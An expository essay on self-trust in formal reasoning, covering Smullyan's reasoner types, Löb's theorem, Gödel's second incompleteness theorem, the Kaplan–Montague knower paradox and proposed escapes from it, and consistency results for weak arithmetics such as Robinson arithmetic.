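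The first four steps, which do not depend on the doctor, show that if the reasoner ever believes k, it will believe p. If it ever believes p, it will also believe k, because p makes the islander's remark true. The reasoner can work out both facts, so it can treat Bk and Bp as interchangeable, which makes k equivalent to Bp → p. The islander has therefore only repeated what the doctor said. But because he said it about himself, a reasoner that trusts the doctor comes to believe that the islander is a knight. When it notices this belief, it concludes that it will believe in the cure.

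With a different p, the same argument can lead the reasoner to a false belief. Suppose someone persuades the reasoner that if it ever believes the moon is made of cheese, then the moon is made of cheese. This may seem safe to accept, because the conditional is true as long as the reasoner never believes this about the moon. But if an islander then says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the moon is made of cheese", a type 4 reasoner that has accepted the conditional will come to believe that the moon is made of cheese, which makes the conditional false.

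### Löb's theorem

The reasoner with rheumatism needed an islander to make the right remark. Smullyan imagines an island, which he calls Löb's Island, where for every proposition q some inhabitant tells each visitor, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then q is true." He calls a reasoner reflexive if, for every q, there is some p for which it believes p ↔ (Bp → q). Anyone who visits Löb's Island and believes the rules becomes reflexive, but a reasoner can also be reflexive without leaving home. Löb's theorem for reasoners is:

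**If a reflexive type 4 reasoner believes Bp → p, then it believes p.**

In formal systems, B means "provable", and the theorem is that if a reflexive type 4 system proves Bp → p, then it proves p. The diagonal lemma makes ordinary arithmetic reflexive. For any q, applying the lemma to the property "if this sentence is provable, then q" gives the sentence that the islander supplied in the story.

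The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains why this is surprising. Everything that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, proves is true. So "If p is provable, then p" is true for every sentence p of arithmetic. Yet Peano arithmetic proves this statement only when it also proves p. For example, it does not prove "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". That statement is still true, because 0 = 1 is not provable.

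Löb found the theorem while answering a question from Henkin. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence h equivalent to its own provability, so that the system proves h ↔ Bh. The system therefore proves Bh → h, and by Löb's theorem it also proves h. So h is provable and true, although its resemblance to the truth-teller might suggest that it could equally well be unprovable and false. On the island, the corresponding remark is "You will believe that I am a knight." A reflexive type 4 reasoner will believe it, so if the rules hold, the islander is a knight. If he says instead, "You will never believe that I am a knave", the reasoner will believe that he is a knave, and he will be one.

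The theorem is also used in game theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, each program's search for a proof can succeed only if the other's does. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both succeed.

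In Inference, Priest finds the same structure in the proof of Löb's theorem and Curry's argument. The standard explanation for why only Curry's argument is a paradox is that the two differ in one premise. Curry's argument assumes that its own sentence is true exactly when what it says holds, and most logicians reject this assumption for some sentences. Löb's proof makes no such assumption about provability in general. It takes Bp → p as a premise for one sentence p and shows that any system that proves this premise also proves p.

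Priest is not satisfied with this explanation. Defenders of the standard view say that some instances of the principle about truth are false, but every instance of Bp → p is true if the arithmetic is sound. He argues that a good theory of arithmetic should be able to prove these truths, which would require a logic weaker than classical logic. His argument does not show that a classical reasoner can safely adopt them.

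### Putting a contradiction for p

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which p is a contradiction, ⊥. The premise Bp → p becomes B⊥ → ⊥, which means that if the reasoner believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true. No contradiction is true, so this is equivalent to ¬B⊥, the statement that the reasoner does not believe a contradiction. A reasoner that believes in its own consistency therefore believes in its own accuracy about a single sentence, ⊥. By Löb's theorem, a reflexive type 4 reasoner with this belief will believe ⊥.

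The islander's remark changes in the same way. "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then a contradiction is true" is equivalent to "You will never believe that I'm a knight". In symbols, k ↔ (Bk → ⊥) is equivalent to k ↔ ¬Bk.

One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose that a system of arithmetic proves Bp → p, and that we add ¬p to its axioms. The enlarged system then proves ¬Bp, meaning that the original system does not prove p. If the enlarged system were inconsistent, the original system would prove p by contradiction. This argument can be carried out within the enlarged system, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that the original system proves p.

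*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems. A theory is covered if it contains IΣ₁, a fragment of Peano arithmetic that limits induction to relatively simple formulas, and if its axioms meet a technical condition, roughly that a program can tell which sentences are axioms.

The harm self-trust does to a reflexive type 4 reasoner thus depends on what the reasoner trusts itself about. If it trusts itself about the cure, it gains one belief, which may be true. If it trusts itself to be consistent, it comes to believe a contradiction and infers everything else from it. A conceited reasoner of this type trusts itself about every p, so by Löb's theorem it believes each p without needing a contradiction first. The conceited type 1 reasoner that heard the islander's remark only became peculiar, because it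 did not know enough about its own beliefs to carry out Löb's argument.

### Modest reasoners

Smullyan calls a reasoner "modest" if it believes Bp → p only when it believes p. Trusting itself in that case is not conceited, because Bp → p follows from p by ordinary logic. A modest reasoner does not assume that beliefs it has yet to form would be true. By Löb's theorem, every reflexive type 4 reasoner is modest.

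A reasoner of type G is a type 4 reasoner that also believes itself modest. In symbols, it believes B(Bp → p) → Bp for every p. *Forever Undecided* proves that the following descriptions fit exactly the same reasoners:

- a type 4 reasoner that is reflexive
- a type 4 reasoner that is modest
- a type 4 reasoner that believes it is modest
- a type 3 reasoner that believes it is modest

Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently showed that a type 3 reasoner that believes itself modest can prove that it notices its own beliefs, which makes it a type 4 reasoner. Ordinary arithmetic is of type G, and logicians call the modal logic of such systems GL, for Gödel and Löb.

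A type G reasoner cannot protect itself by refusing to believe the islander, because it already has a belief like the one his remark would give it. It knows that if it were inconsistent, it would believe everything, including that it is consistent. It also knows that if it believed itself consistent, it would be inconsistent. So it believes "I am consistent exactly when I never believe that I am consistent", which has the form p ↔ ¬Bp.

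### What a modest reasoner can believe about itself

Several other beliefs about itself have consequences for a type G reasoner:

| What it believes | What follows |
|---|---|
| "I will never believe p", for some p | It is inconsistent |
| "Whatever I believe that I believe, I do believe" | It is unstable or inconsistent |
| "I am inconsistent" | It is unstable or inconsistent |
| "At least one of my beliefs is false" | It is right |

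The first row may be the strangest, because people often say that they have no opinion on some subject and never will. But an inconsistent reasoner believes everything, so a reasoner that fails to believe even one thing is consistent. A type G reasoner knows this. If it believed that it would never believe the moon was made of cheese, it would infer that it was consistent, and by Löb's theorem it would then be inconsistent. For the same reason, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in Peano arithmetic.

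The second row concerns stability, a much weaker condition than accuracy. A reasoner that believes itself stable believes BBp → Bp for every p, including BB⊥ → B⊥. This is self-trust about the sentence B⊥, so by Löb's theorem the reasoner comes to believe B⊥, i.e. that it is inconsistent. If it is in fact stable, it also believes ⊥, and so is inconsistent. Therefore, a stable and consistent reasoner cannot believe itself stable.

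A reasoner that believes it is inconsistent may still be consistent, but it has at least one false belief. One example is the theory that consists of Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, because otherwise Peano arithmetic could refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency. Yet the theory proves its own inconsistency, because it contains all of Peano arithmetic and so must be inconsistent if Peano arithmetic is. It is also unstable, because it proves that it proves a contradiction but doesn't actually prove one.

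A stable reasoner cannot wrongly believe that it is inconsistent, because if it believes that it believes a contradiction, then it does believe one. A type G reasoner cannot believe that it is consistent without becoming inconsistent. So a type G reasoner that is both stable and consistent can never decide whether it is consistent.

Every type G reasoner is afraid that believing in its own consistency would make it inconsistent. Smullyan calls such a reasoner timid. A type 4 reasoner need not be timid, but it knows that if it were, its fear would be justified. Therefore, if a type 4 reasoner believes that it is timid, it is timid.

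The last row of the table holds for any reasoner. If the belief "At least one of my beliefs is false" were false, the reasoner would have at least one false belief, which would make the quoted statement true.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Standard logics of knowledge and belief describe reasoners that trust their own beliefs where a modest reasoner would not. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach argues that most of these logics therefore fail for agents that can think about self-referential sentences. He lists what Löb's proof requires: a self-referential sentence of the right kind, a reasoner that draws conclusions from its beliefs, positive introspection, and the rule that the reasoner believes every theorem of the logic. Löb's theorem holds in any logic that meets these conditions. If the logic also includes the claim that the reasoner is accurate or consistent,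 the reasoner believes that claim, and the logic contradicts itself.

In S5, with K for "knows", Kp → p holds for every p. The reasoner knows every theorem, so it knows Kp → p. Löb's theorem, with K in place of B, then gives Kp for every p, so the reasoner knows everything, including falsehoods. Positive introspection in S5 follows from negative introspection together with the truth of what is known. Hintikka rejected negative introspection for knowledge but kept positive introspection, so his logic, S4, fails in the same way.

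A logic by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief has a different weakness. One of its theorems is that the reasoner believes Bp → p for every p, so the reasoner is conceited. By Löb's theorem, the reasoner then believes everything, even though the logic has an axiom that the reasoner's beliefs are consistent.

There are two ways to repair these logics. One, used in GL, is to keep Löb's theorem and stop assuming that the reasoner is accurate or consistent. The other, which Ahrenbach chooses, is to keep both assumptions and give up introspection. In his logics, a reasoner can believe that it is raining without believing that it believes so, and can be ignorant of something without knowing that it is ignorant. He keeps the assumptions because he thinks that giving up the truth of knowledge would need a robust philosophical defence, and that a logic of belief without consistency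 would describe how people think rather than how they should.

He also has to reject some principles that would bring positive introspection back, such as the principle that whoever believes p believes that they know p. Since whoever knows p believes it, this would imply that whoever believes p believes that they believe p. His principle of reasonable belief is weaker, and requires only that whoever believes p considers it possible that they know p. A second version of the logic requires even less, only that their knowledge does not rule out that they know p.

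Neither version is safe from every self-referential statement. Both make Moore sentences impossible to believe consistently, so the islander's original remark still makes the reasoner inconsistent. Both also keep the principles that whatever is known is true and that the reasoner knows every theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that similar principles lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "This sentence is not known by anyone."

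Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem fails in the first version by describing a reasoner that considers only one situation possible. In that situation, p is false and the reasoner would still consider only that situation possible, so it would not believe p. Bp → p is therefore true there, and the reasoner believes Bp → p without believing p. But this example also satisfies every axiom of KD45, which Ahrenbach rejects. It shows that the first version's axioms alone do not imply Löb's theorem, but it does not show that they remain safe when someone adds self-referential sentences.

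A consistent reasoner of this kind must nevertheless give up negative introspection, and the proof does not need Löb's theorem. Suppose that p ↔ ¬Bp is a theorem. If the reasoner does not believe p, then by negative introspection it believes ¬Bp, and so infers p. It therefore believes p either way, and the logic proves Bp. From Bp and the equivalence, the logic also proves ¬p. The reasoner believes every theorem, so it believes both p and ¬p.

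### Whether these logics need self-referential sentences

The defence that the standard logics contain no self-referential sentences depends on treating "believes" as an operator rather than a predicate. A predicate, like "is short", applies to the name of a sentence. If "believes" is a predicate, a language with enough names, or enough arithmetic to number its sentences, contains sentences that refer to themselves. An operator, like "not", attaches directly to a sentence to make a longer one. The language then has no names for its sentences, so the diagonal lemma does not apply.

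Grim (1993) quotes two philosophers who thought that this removes the difficulty. Richard Montague had shown that treating necessity as a predicate means giving up nearly all of modal logic, but he found that necessity has natural interpretations as an operator. Hilary Putnam likewise said that treating necessity as an operator creates no paradox. According to *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* (2010), Montague and Richmond Thomason both took the paradoxes about knowledge and belief as a compelling reason to use languages in which harmful self-reference is impossible.

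On this reading, KD45 remains consistent when the reasoner hears the islander's remark. In KD45, one can prove that the reasoner never believes p ↔ ¬Bp, because believing it would make the reasoner inconsistent, which the logic rules out. A visitor who obeys KD45 must therefore refuse to believe the rules of the island, as Smullyan advises. KD45 would be inconsistent only if the equivalence were one of its theorems.

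Ahrenbach insists that a logic for agents like people needs self-referential sentences, and points out that logicians already use self-reference in these logics when they study common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if it is true and everyone in the group knows that it is common knowledge, so the definition refers to itself.

Common knowledge does not support his conclusion. Its definition is circular, but it does not make any statement true on condition that someone fails to know it. S5 with common knowledge has models, so adding common knowledge does not produce a contradiction. Löb's proof, by contrast, needs a sentence ψ for which ψ ↔ (Bψ → p). When p is a contradiction, ψ is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it.

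His other argument is stronger. A language with only a belief operator cannot express "She does not believe the sentence on the blackboard", an ordinary sentence that may turn out to be about itself. *Languages with Self Reference II* argues that modal logics lose their apparent advantage over languages with a belief predicate once they allow self-reference and the substitution of one expression for another. Grim also doubts that choosing between operators and predicates is enough to avoid the paradoxes.

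The dispute is therefore about which reasoners the logic should describe. The operator is enough to analyse a card game, which involves only the players' beliefs about the cards and each other's beliefs. But a program that examines its own code, or proves theorems about another program's proofs, has to refer to sentences by name. If it also knows enough arithmetic, it cannot reject the equivalence, although a visitor to the island can.

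## Which assumptions about knowledge turn a liar-like sentence into a contradiction?

People can describe an inconsistent reasoner without contradicting themselves. "She believes that the moon is made of cheese, and she also believes that it is not" may be true. But nobody can know a falsehood, so if a theory implies that she knows both things, it also implies that the moon is and is not made of cheese, and the theory itself is inconsistent. In 1960 the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that three plausible assumptions about knowledge are enough to make a theory inconsistent in this way. Their argument, known as the knower paradox, grew out of a puzzle about a surprise examination.

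### From the surprise examination to the knower

A teacher announces that there will be one test next week, on Wednesday or Friday, and that it will be a surprise. A student objects that this is impossible. If the test were on Friday, she would know by Thursday night, so it would not be a surprise. That leaves Wednesday, but now that she has worked this out, a test on Wednesday would not be a surprise either. The teacher gives the test on Wednesday, and the student is surprised.

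Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, reports that nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle had produced no agreed solution. He shows that the student's argument depends on what "surprise" means. If it means that she cannot deduce the date merely from the fact that there will be a test that week, she can rule out Friday but not Wednesday. To rule out Wednesday too, she has to take "surprise" to mean that nobody can deduce the date from the announcement itself, which makes the announcement self-referential.

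Kaplan and Montague made the self-reference explicit and reduced the number of days on which the surprise test could fall. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test* (Ghari, 2014) sets out the one-day version. The teacher says, roughly, that unless the student knows this announcement to be false, there will be a test tomorrow and the student cannot learn that from the announcement. The zero-day version drops the test and leaves only "You know that this announcement is false."

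Let Kp mean that the reasoner knows p, and let d be the zero-day announcement, so that d ↔ K¬d. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence in a theory that has a predicate for knowledge and enough arithmetic. If q is ¬d, then q ↔ ¬Kq, which is the islander's equivalence with knowledge in place of belief.

### The contradiction

Kaplan and Montague make three assumptions, which hold for every p and q:

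- Truth: if the reasoner knows p, then p is true. In symbols, Kp → p.
- Self-trust: the reasoner knows that if it knows p, then p is true. In symbols, K(Kp → p).
- Closure: if the reasoner knows p, and q follows from p by logic and arithmetic, then the reasoner knows q.

The contradiction takes seven steps:

1. By the diagonal lemma, d ↔ K¬d.
2. By truth, K¬d → ¬d.
3. If d were true, then K¬d would hold by step 1, and ¬d by step 2. So ¬d.
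4. Apart from logic and arithmetic, this argument for ¬d used only K¬d → ¬d. So ¬d follows from K¬d → ¬d.
5. By self-trust, the reasoner knows K¬d → ¬d.
6. By closure, the reasoner knows ¬d. So K¬d.
7. By step 1, d, which contradicts step 3.

The reasoner never has to know that it knows something, so giving up introspection, as Ahrenbach does to avoid Löb's theorem, does not block the argument.

The argument applies even to an omniscient being, which would meet all three conditions because it would know every truth and no falsehoods. In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim uses the paradox to argue that no such being can exist.

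Without the truth assumption, K could just as well stand for belief. It still follows from steps 4 to 7 that the reasoner believes ¬d and that d is true. The reasoner therefore has a false belief, but the theory describing the reasoner is consistent. This happened to Smullyan's conceited type 1 reasoner when it heard the islander's remark. The theory becomes inconsistent only if we add the assumption that everything this reasoner believes is true.

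### Montague's shorter proof

In 1963 Montague replaced self-trust and closure with a single rule, necessitation, under which the reasoner knows whatever the theory proves. He used a sentence δ equivalent to "The reasoner does not know δ".

1. By the diagonal lemma, δ ↔ ¬Kδ.
2. By truth, Kδ → δ. Together with step 1, this gives Kδ → ¬Kδ.
3. So ¬Kδ.
4. By step 1, δ.
5. The theory has now proved δ, so by necessitation, Kδ. This contradicts step 3.

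The proof still involves self-trust. Alexander and Pedersen (2023) point out in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* that a theory containing the principle Kp → p also proves it, so by necessitation the reasoner knows it.

If we read K as "it is true that", δ becomes the liar sentence. The proof then gives Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a predicate that applies to the name of each sentence exactly when that sentence holds. Such a predicate would satisfy both of Montague's assumptions. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes the results about knowledge and necessity as generalisations of Tarski's theorem. These results show that a notion much weaker than truth can still produce a contradiction.

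### The believer

In 1980 Richmond Thomason gave a version for belief, which does not assume that the reasoner's beliefs are true. He proved that a reasoner believes everything if it believes arithmetic and every logically valid sentence, draws conclusions from its beliefs, and is, in Smullyan's terms, normal and conceited. *Languages with Self Reference II*, by the computer scientist Donald Perlis, lists these conditions.

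Arithmetic supplies a sentence p for which the reasoner believes p ↔ ¬Bp. Like the conceited type 1 reasoner on the island, it comes to believe both p and ¬Bp. Because it is normal, its belief in p leads it to believe Bp as well. This contradicts ¬Bp, and everything else follows from the contradiction. Löb's theorem leads to the same result but requires a reasoner that knows it is normal.

Thomason's theory remains consistent, since a reasoner that believes every sentence meets all his conditions. To get a contradiction, we have to add the assumption that the reasoner is consistent. Ghari reports such a version from the philosopher Paul Égré, which assumes closure, positive introspection, consistency and necessitation. The proof is Smullyan's consistency predicament, carried out in the theory instead of by the reasoner, so the theory itself is contradictory.

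The table lists what each proof assumes.

| Assumption | Kaplan and Montague | Montague | Thomason | Égré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Self-trust | Yes | Follows from necessitation | Yes | Follows from necessitation |
| Closure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Necessitation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive introspection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | No | No | No | Yes |
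| What breaks down | The theory | The theory | The reasoner's beliefs | The theory |

Self-trust is the only assumption all four proofs share. In Égré's version the reasoner trusts itself only to be consistent, and in the other three it trusts itself to be right.

### Giving up closure

Chow thinks we can resolve a paradox without deciding which assumption is wrong. If several assumptions about knowledge cannot all be true, pointing this out to the student is enough to explain why her argument went wrong. But anyone who wants a theory of knowledge, or a program that reasons about what it knows, has to choose which assumption to give up. Few people would give up the assumption that whatever is known is true, because "knowledge" that might be false is only belief.

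Rejecting closure still leaves a similar contradiction, although closure looks like a better candidate for rejection. Nobody knows all the consequences of what they know, or every theorem of arithmetic, but the argument can be restated without assuming that anyone does. Let K′p mean that p follows from something the reasoner knows. Closure holds for K′ by definition, however few conclusions the reasoner draws, because a consequence of a consequence of what they know is also a consequence of what they know. Truth holds for K′ too, since whatever follows from a truth is true. If the reasoner knows this, self-trust also holds, and Kaplan and Montague's argument works with K′ in place of K.

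*The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure* (Cross, 2001) presents a version of the paradox that does not assume closure, in order to undermine an argument against closure. If the contradiction arises with or without closure, it is not a good reason to blame closure in particular. Gabriel Uzquiano disputed Cross's argument in 2004.

One could reply that the construction with K′ requires more self-trust than the original, because the reasoner has to know that everything that follows from its knowledge is true, including consequences that nobody has drawn. Someone who rejects closure might deny that anybody knows this. But then they avoid the contradiction by limiting self-trust, since rejecting closure alone was not enough to avoid it.

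### Giving up self-trust

Alexander and Pedersen show that limiting the reasoner's self-trust is enough to avoid the contradiction. In their theory, the reasoner knows the valid sentences of logic, draws conclusions from what it knows, and knows that d ↔ K¬d. Whatever it knows is true, but it does not know that its knowledge is always true.

The proof that the theory is consistent uses a reasoner that knows exactly what follows from its starting principles. Let d be false. The reasoner does not know ¬d, because ¬d does not follow from those principles without self-trust. So d and K¬d are both false, and d ↔ K¬d holds. An outsider who knows that the reasoner is always right can work out that d is false, but the reasoner cannot. Smullyan's accurate visitor was in the same position when she had no opinion about her own accuracy.

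To address the worry that some other reasonable principle, missing from the theory, would bring the contradiction back, Alexander and Pedersen prove a more general result. They show that adding any "generic" set of principles to the theory keeps it consistent. A set is generic if it stays true of the reasoner whatever further assumptions we add to its knowledge. A slightly weaker condition is also sufficient, and it allows positive introspection alongside the principles about logic. The principle that knowledge is true is not generic, because adding a false assumption would make it fail.

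*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof of William Reinhardt's theorem that a machine cannot know both its own code and that everything it knows is true. Suppose the machine is a program that lists everything it knows. If it knows its code, it can translate "I know p" into the arithmetical claim that a program with this code will eventually list p. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to "This program will never list this sentence." If the program listed the sentence, the sentence would be true, because the machine would know it, and also false, because it had been listed. So the program never lists the sentence, which makes it true. If the machine knows that its knowledge is true, it can follow this argument and conclude that the sentence is true, so the program does list it, which is a contradiction. Alexander and Pedersen note that researchers have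 used the same limit on self-trust to construct a machine that does know its own code.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) considers the main objection to this solution, which is that truth is part of the definition of knowledge, so anyone who understands the word "know" should know that whatever they know is true. It replies with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge. Mathematicians might come to know that mathematics is sound through an argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one.

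This reply is more convincing for formal systems than for people. Peano arithmetic proves only truths but cannot prove that it does, so such a system is not unusual. A person who has followed the paradox, however, has probably noticed that knowledge must be true. She would have to say she does not know that ¬d is true if it is known, although she sees no exception to the rule.

### Keeping truth, closure and necessitation

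*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) keeps truth, closure and necessitation, but changes how the theory expresses the principle that knowledge is true. Kaplan and Montague wrote this principle as Kp → p. Gorbow adds a truth predicate T and writes K(s) → T(s), meaning that for every sentence s, if the reasoner knows s, then s is true.

The two versions would be equivalent if T(s) ↔ s held for every s, but the liar paradox shows that no consistent theory of this kind can include that principle. Gorbow uses a weaker theory of truth by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. If the theory proves either s or T(s), it also proves the other, but we cannot in general infer T(s) when we have only supposed s.

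Montague's proof then stops before it reaches a contradiction. Suppose that the reasoner knows δ. Then δ is true, and since δ is equivalent to ¬Kδ, the sentence "The reasoner knows δ" is not true. To get a contradiction, we would have to infer from our supposition that this sentence is true, and the theory does not allow that inference.

Gorbow's system can neither prove nor refute δ. If it proved δ, then by necessitation it would prove Kδ, which is equivalent to ¬δ. If it proved ¬δ, it would prove Kδ, therefore T(δ), and therefore δ. Either proof would make the system inconsistent, and Gorbow proves that it is consistent.

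The system has to limit positive introspection, the principle that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it. If this principle held for δ, Kδ would imply that "The reasoner knows δ" is true. But Kδ already implies that this sentence is not true, so the system would prove ¬Kδ, and hence δ. By necessitation it would then prove Kδ, which contradicts ¬Kδ. Gorbow therefore allows positive introspection for a large class of sentences, but not for δ.

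The Friedman–Sheard theory also has a well-known defect, which Gorbow's system inherits. For some property of numbers, it proves of 0, 1, 2 and every later number that it has the property, yet it also proves that some number lacks it. These statements cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, but no contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. Gorbow's consistency proof therefore interprets the system one finite part at a time.

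### Levels of knowledge

An older way to avoid the paradox is to divide knowledge into levels. Level 1 knowledge applies only to sentences that do not mention knowledge. Level 2 knowledge also applies to sentences that mention level 1 knowledge, and so on. "Nobody knows this sentence" then has to specify a level. If it says "Nobody has level 1 knowledge of this sentence", it mentions knowledge, so nobody can have level 1 knowledge of it. So the sentence is true, and people can know this at level 2.

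Gorbow objects that levels are hard to justify philosophically and hinder useful self-reference, such as the definition of common knowledge. Ordinary speakers would also find it hard to choose a level. Suppose that Ann says, "I know everything that Ben knows", and Ben says, "I know everything that Ann knows." For each remark to cover what the other person knows about these two remarks, each "know" must be of a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

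Levels are easier to justify if they represent stages in time. Perlis imagines a reasoner with exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has only two beliefs, it then has three, so the new belief is false even though it correctly described the reasoner's earlier state. Self-trust can go wrong in a similar way, because a reasoner that adopts a belief about all its beliefs changes what that belief is about. Perlis nevertheless looks for a single theory without levels, partly because such theories are much simpler to study.

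### Knowledge as an operator

Montague's own response was to treat necessity as an operator instead of a predicate. Perlis shows that an operator language can produce a self-contradictory sentence without any names. Suppose that it has an operator Sub for substitution, where Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to the sentence that results when we replace every A in P, except the last, with Q. Now take this sentence:

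Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

The sentence Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P) is equivalent to the result of replacing the first two Ps in ¬Sub(P, P, P) with ¬Sub(P, P, P). That result is the original sentence with ¬ in front, so the sentence is equivalent to its own negation.

This is closer to the liar paradox than to the knower paradox, and one could attribute it to the rule for Sub. Perlis therefore also considers weaker rules for truth and substitution, which are consistent on their own. Adding S5's knowledge operator to them lets him construct a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", and Montague's contradiction follows.

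In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim reaches a similar result by a different method. An operator can apply to a sentence but not to a code number, so Grim gives each formula another sentence as its code. If the language can generalise about sentences and describe the substitution that the diagonal lemma needs, the lemma holds for operators too, and the paradox follows. Grim also cites philosophers and computer scientists who keep knowledge or necessity as a predicate and avoid the paradox by restricting what the predicate can express. He concludes that the danger comes from how much the language can express, whether it uses predicates or operators.

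### "I have a false belief"

Restricting the language is a poor solution if, as Perlis argues, reasoners need what it removes. An intelligent reasoner should be able to think "I have a false belief", which in symbols is ∃x(Bel(x) & ¬True(x)). This is a sensible belief for anyone who makes mistakes. The reasoner cannot express it by listing examples, because once it recognises that a belief is false, it no longer holds that belief. It has to make a general claim about all its beliefs, including this one. Perlis adds that people also talk about wording, as when someone says they would have understood a remark if it had used "John" instead of "Mr Smith".

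He proposes a consistent theory that can express such thoughts. It defines knowledge as true belief and restricts the rule for truth, so that a sentence and the claim that it is true are not always equivalent. The reasoner believes everything provable in the original theory, before these additions. Whatever it knows is true. Neither belief nor knowledge satisfies both of Montague's assumptions. However, the reasoner's knowledge has odd gaps. Let p be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe p". The theory proves that the reasoner believes the tautology "p or not p", but does not prove that the reasoner knows it.

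Belief in this theory works like provability, so by Löb's theorem the reasoner can believe "If I believe P, then P" only if it already believes P. Perlis considers this too strict. A person might have good grounds for thinking "If I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one" without believing that she has an elder brother. He shows that a consistent theory can include any number of such statements, provided they concern sentences that do not mention belief. But the theory then guarantees necessitation only for sentences of that kind, so the reasoner may fail to believe some of what the theory proves about its own beliefs.

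## How weak must a reasoner be to be safe?

Perlis's reasoner stays consistent because it lacks some beliefs about its own beliefs. A reasoner might also be safe because it knows little arithmetic, or because its logic lacks a rule that the destructive arguments need. We can test whether such a weakness protects a reasoner by removing one ability and checking whether a destructive argument still works.

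### The three derivability conditions

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to a formal system that has enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and meets three further conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first stated such conditions in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them. Each of the three conditions corresponds to one of Smullyan's conditions on reasoners.

| Derivability condition | What Smullyan's reasoner can do |
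|---|---|
| If the system proves p, it proves Bp | Notice each of its beliefs (type 3) |
| It proves B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | Know that it draws conclusions from its beliefs (type 2) |
| It proves Bp → BBp | Know that it notices its beliefs (type 4) |

A system that uses classical logic and meets all three conditions is therefore of type 4. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, explains why Peano arithmetic meets them. The first holds because if Peano arithmetic proves p, some number codes the proof, and Peano arithmetic can carry out the mechanical computation that checks it. The second holds because joining a proof of p to a proof of p → q and adding q as the last line gives a proof of q, and Peano arithmetic can describe this construction. The third requires carrying out the argument for the first inside Peano arithmetic, which takes about a dozen pages.

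The consistency predicament uses all three. The first two let the system show that proving p would lead it to prove ¬Bp, and the third lets it show that it would also prove Bp. The predicament uses the first again once the system has proved p.

A reasoner that lacks only the third condition is of type 3 and can safely believe itself consistent. If it lacks the first, trusting itself may only make it peculiar. If it lacks the second, it may be unable to work out what else its beliefs would lead it to believe.

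B can meet the conditions without meaning "provable". The property of being a sentence also meets them, since Peano arithmetic can prove of any given sentence that it is a sentence. For that property, the theorem implies only that a consistent system cannot prove that ⊥ is not a sentence.

### Very weak arithmetic

A system with too little arithmetic to meet these conditions may still be unsafe. The standard test case is Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has axioms for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, but no principle of induction. Q can calculate any particular sum, but *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) points out that it cannot prove that addition is associative. Q has enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, but it cannot prove that if it is consistent, it does not prove Gödel's sentence. Gödel's argument depends on this step.

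Q still cannot prove its own consistency. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (Visser, 2026) compares two ways of showing this, which have different implications for a reasoner that wants to trust itself.

In 1976, Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson showed that PA⁻, a theory somewhat stronger than Q but still without induction, cannot prove the consistency of even a trivial system. In Visser's version, this system has two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. Its only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its only rule is modus ponens, which derives q from p and p → q. Nobody can derive ⊥ in this system, because doing so would require already having ⊥.

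PA⁻ cannot rule out an infinite "proof" that starts with an endless series of copies of the axiom and ends with an endless series of copies of ⊥ that has no first member. Every ⊥ follows from an earlier ⊥ and the axiom, so each step obeys the rules. Induction would rule this out by showing that there must be a first ⊥. PA⁻ lacks induction, so it cannot prove the system's consistency, but this weakness is harmless.

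Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985 that a theory is inconsistent if it contains Q, has theorems that a program can list, and proves its own consistency. Self-trust would therefore harm even a reasoner as weak as Q. The proof uses a property, definable in Q, such that the numbers with this property obey a stronger theory in which Gödel's argument works. If Q proved that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from its axioms, it would follow that no number with this property codes one. The stronger theory, translated into Q, would then include the consistency of Q, and Gödel's argument would produce a contradiction.

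This method does not work for every weaker theory. The theory R, which is weaker than Q, proves facts about particular numbers but few generalisations. Visser notes that, for one way of writing the consistency statement, R proves a translation of its own consistency statement and is still consistent.

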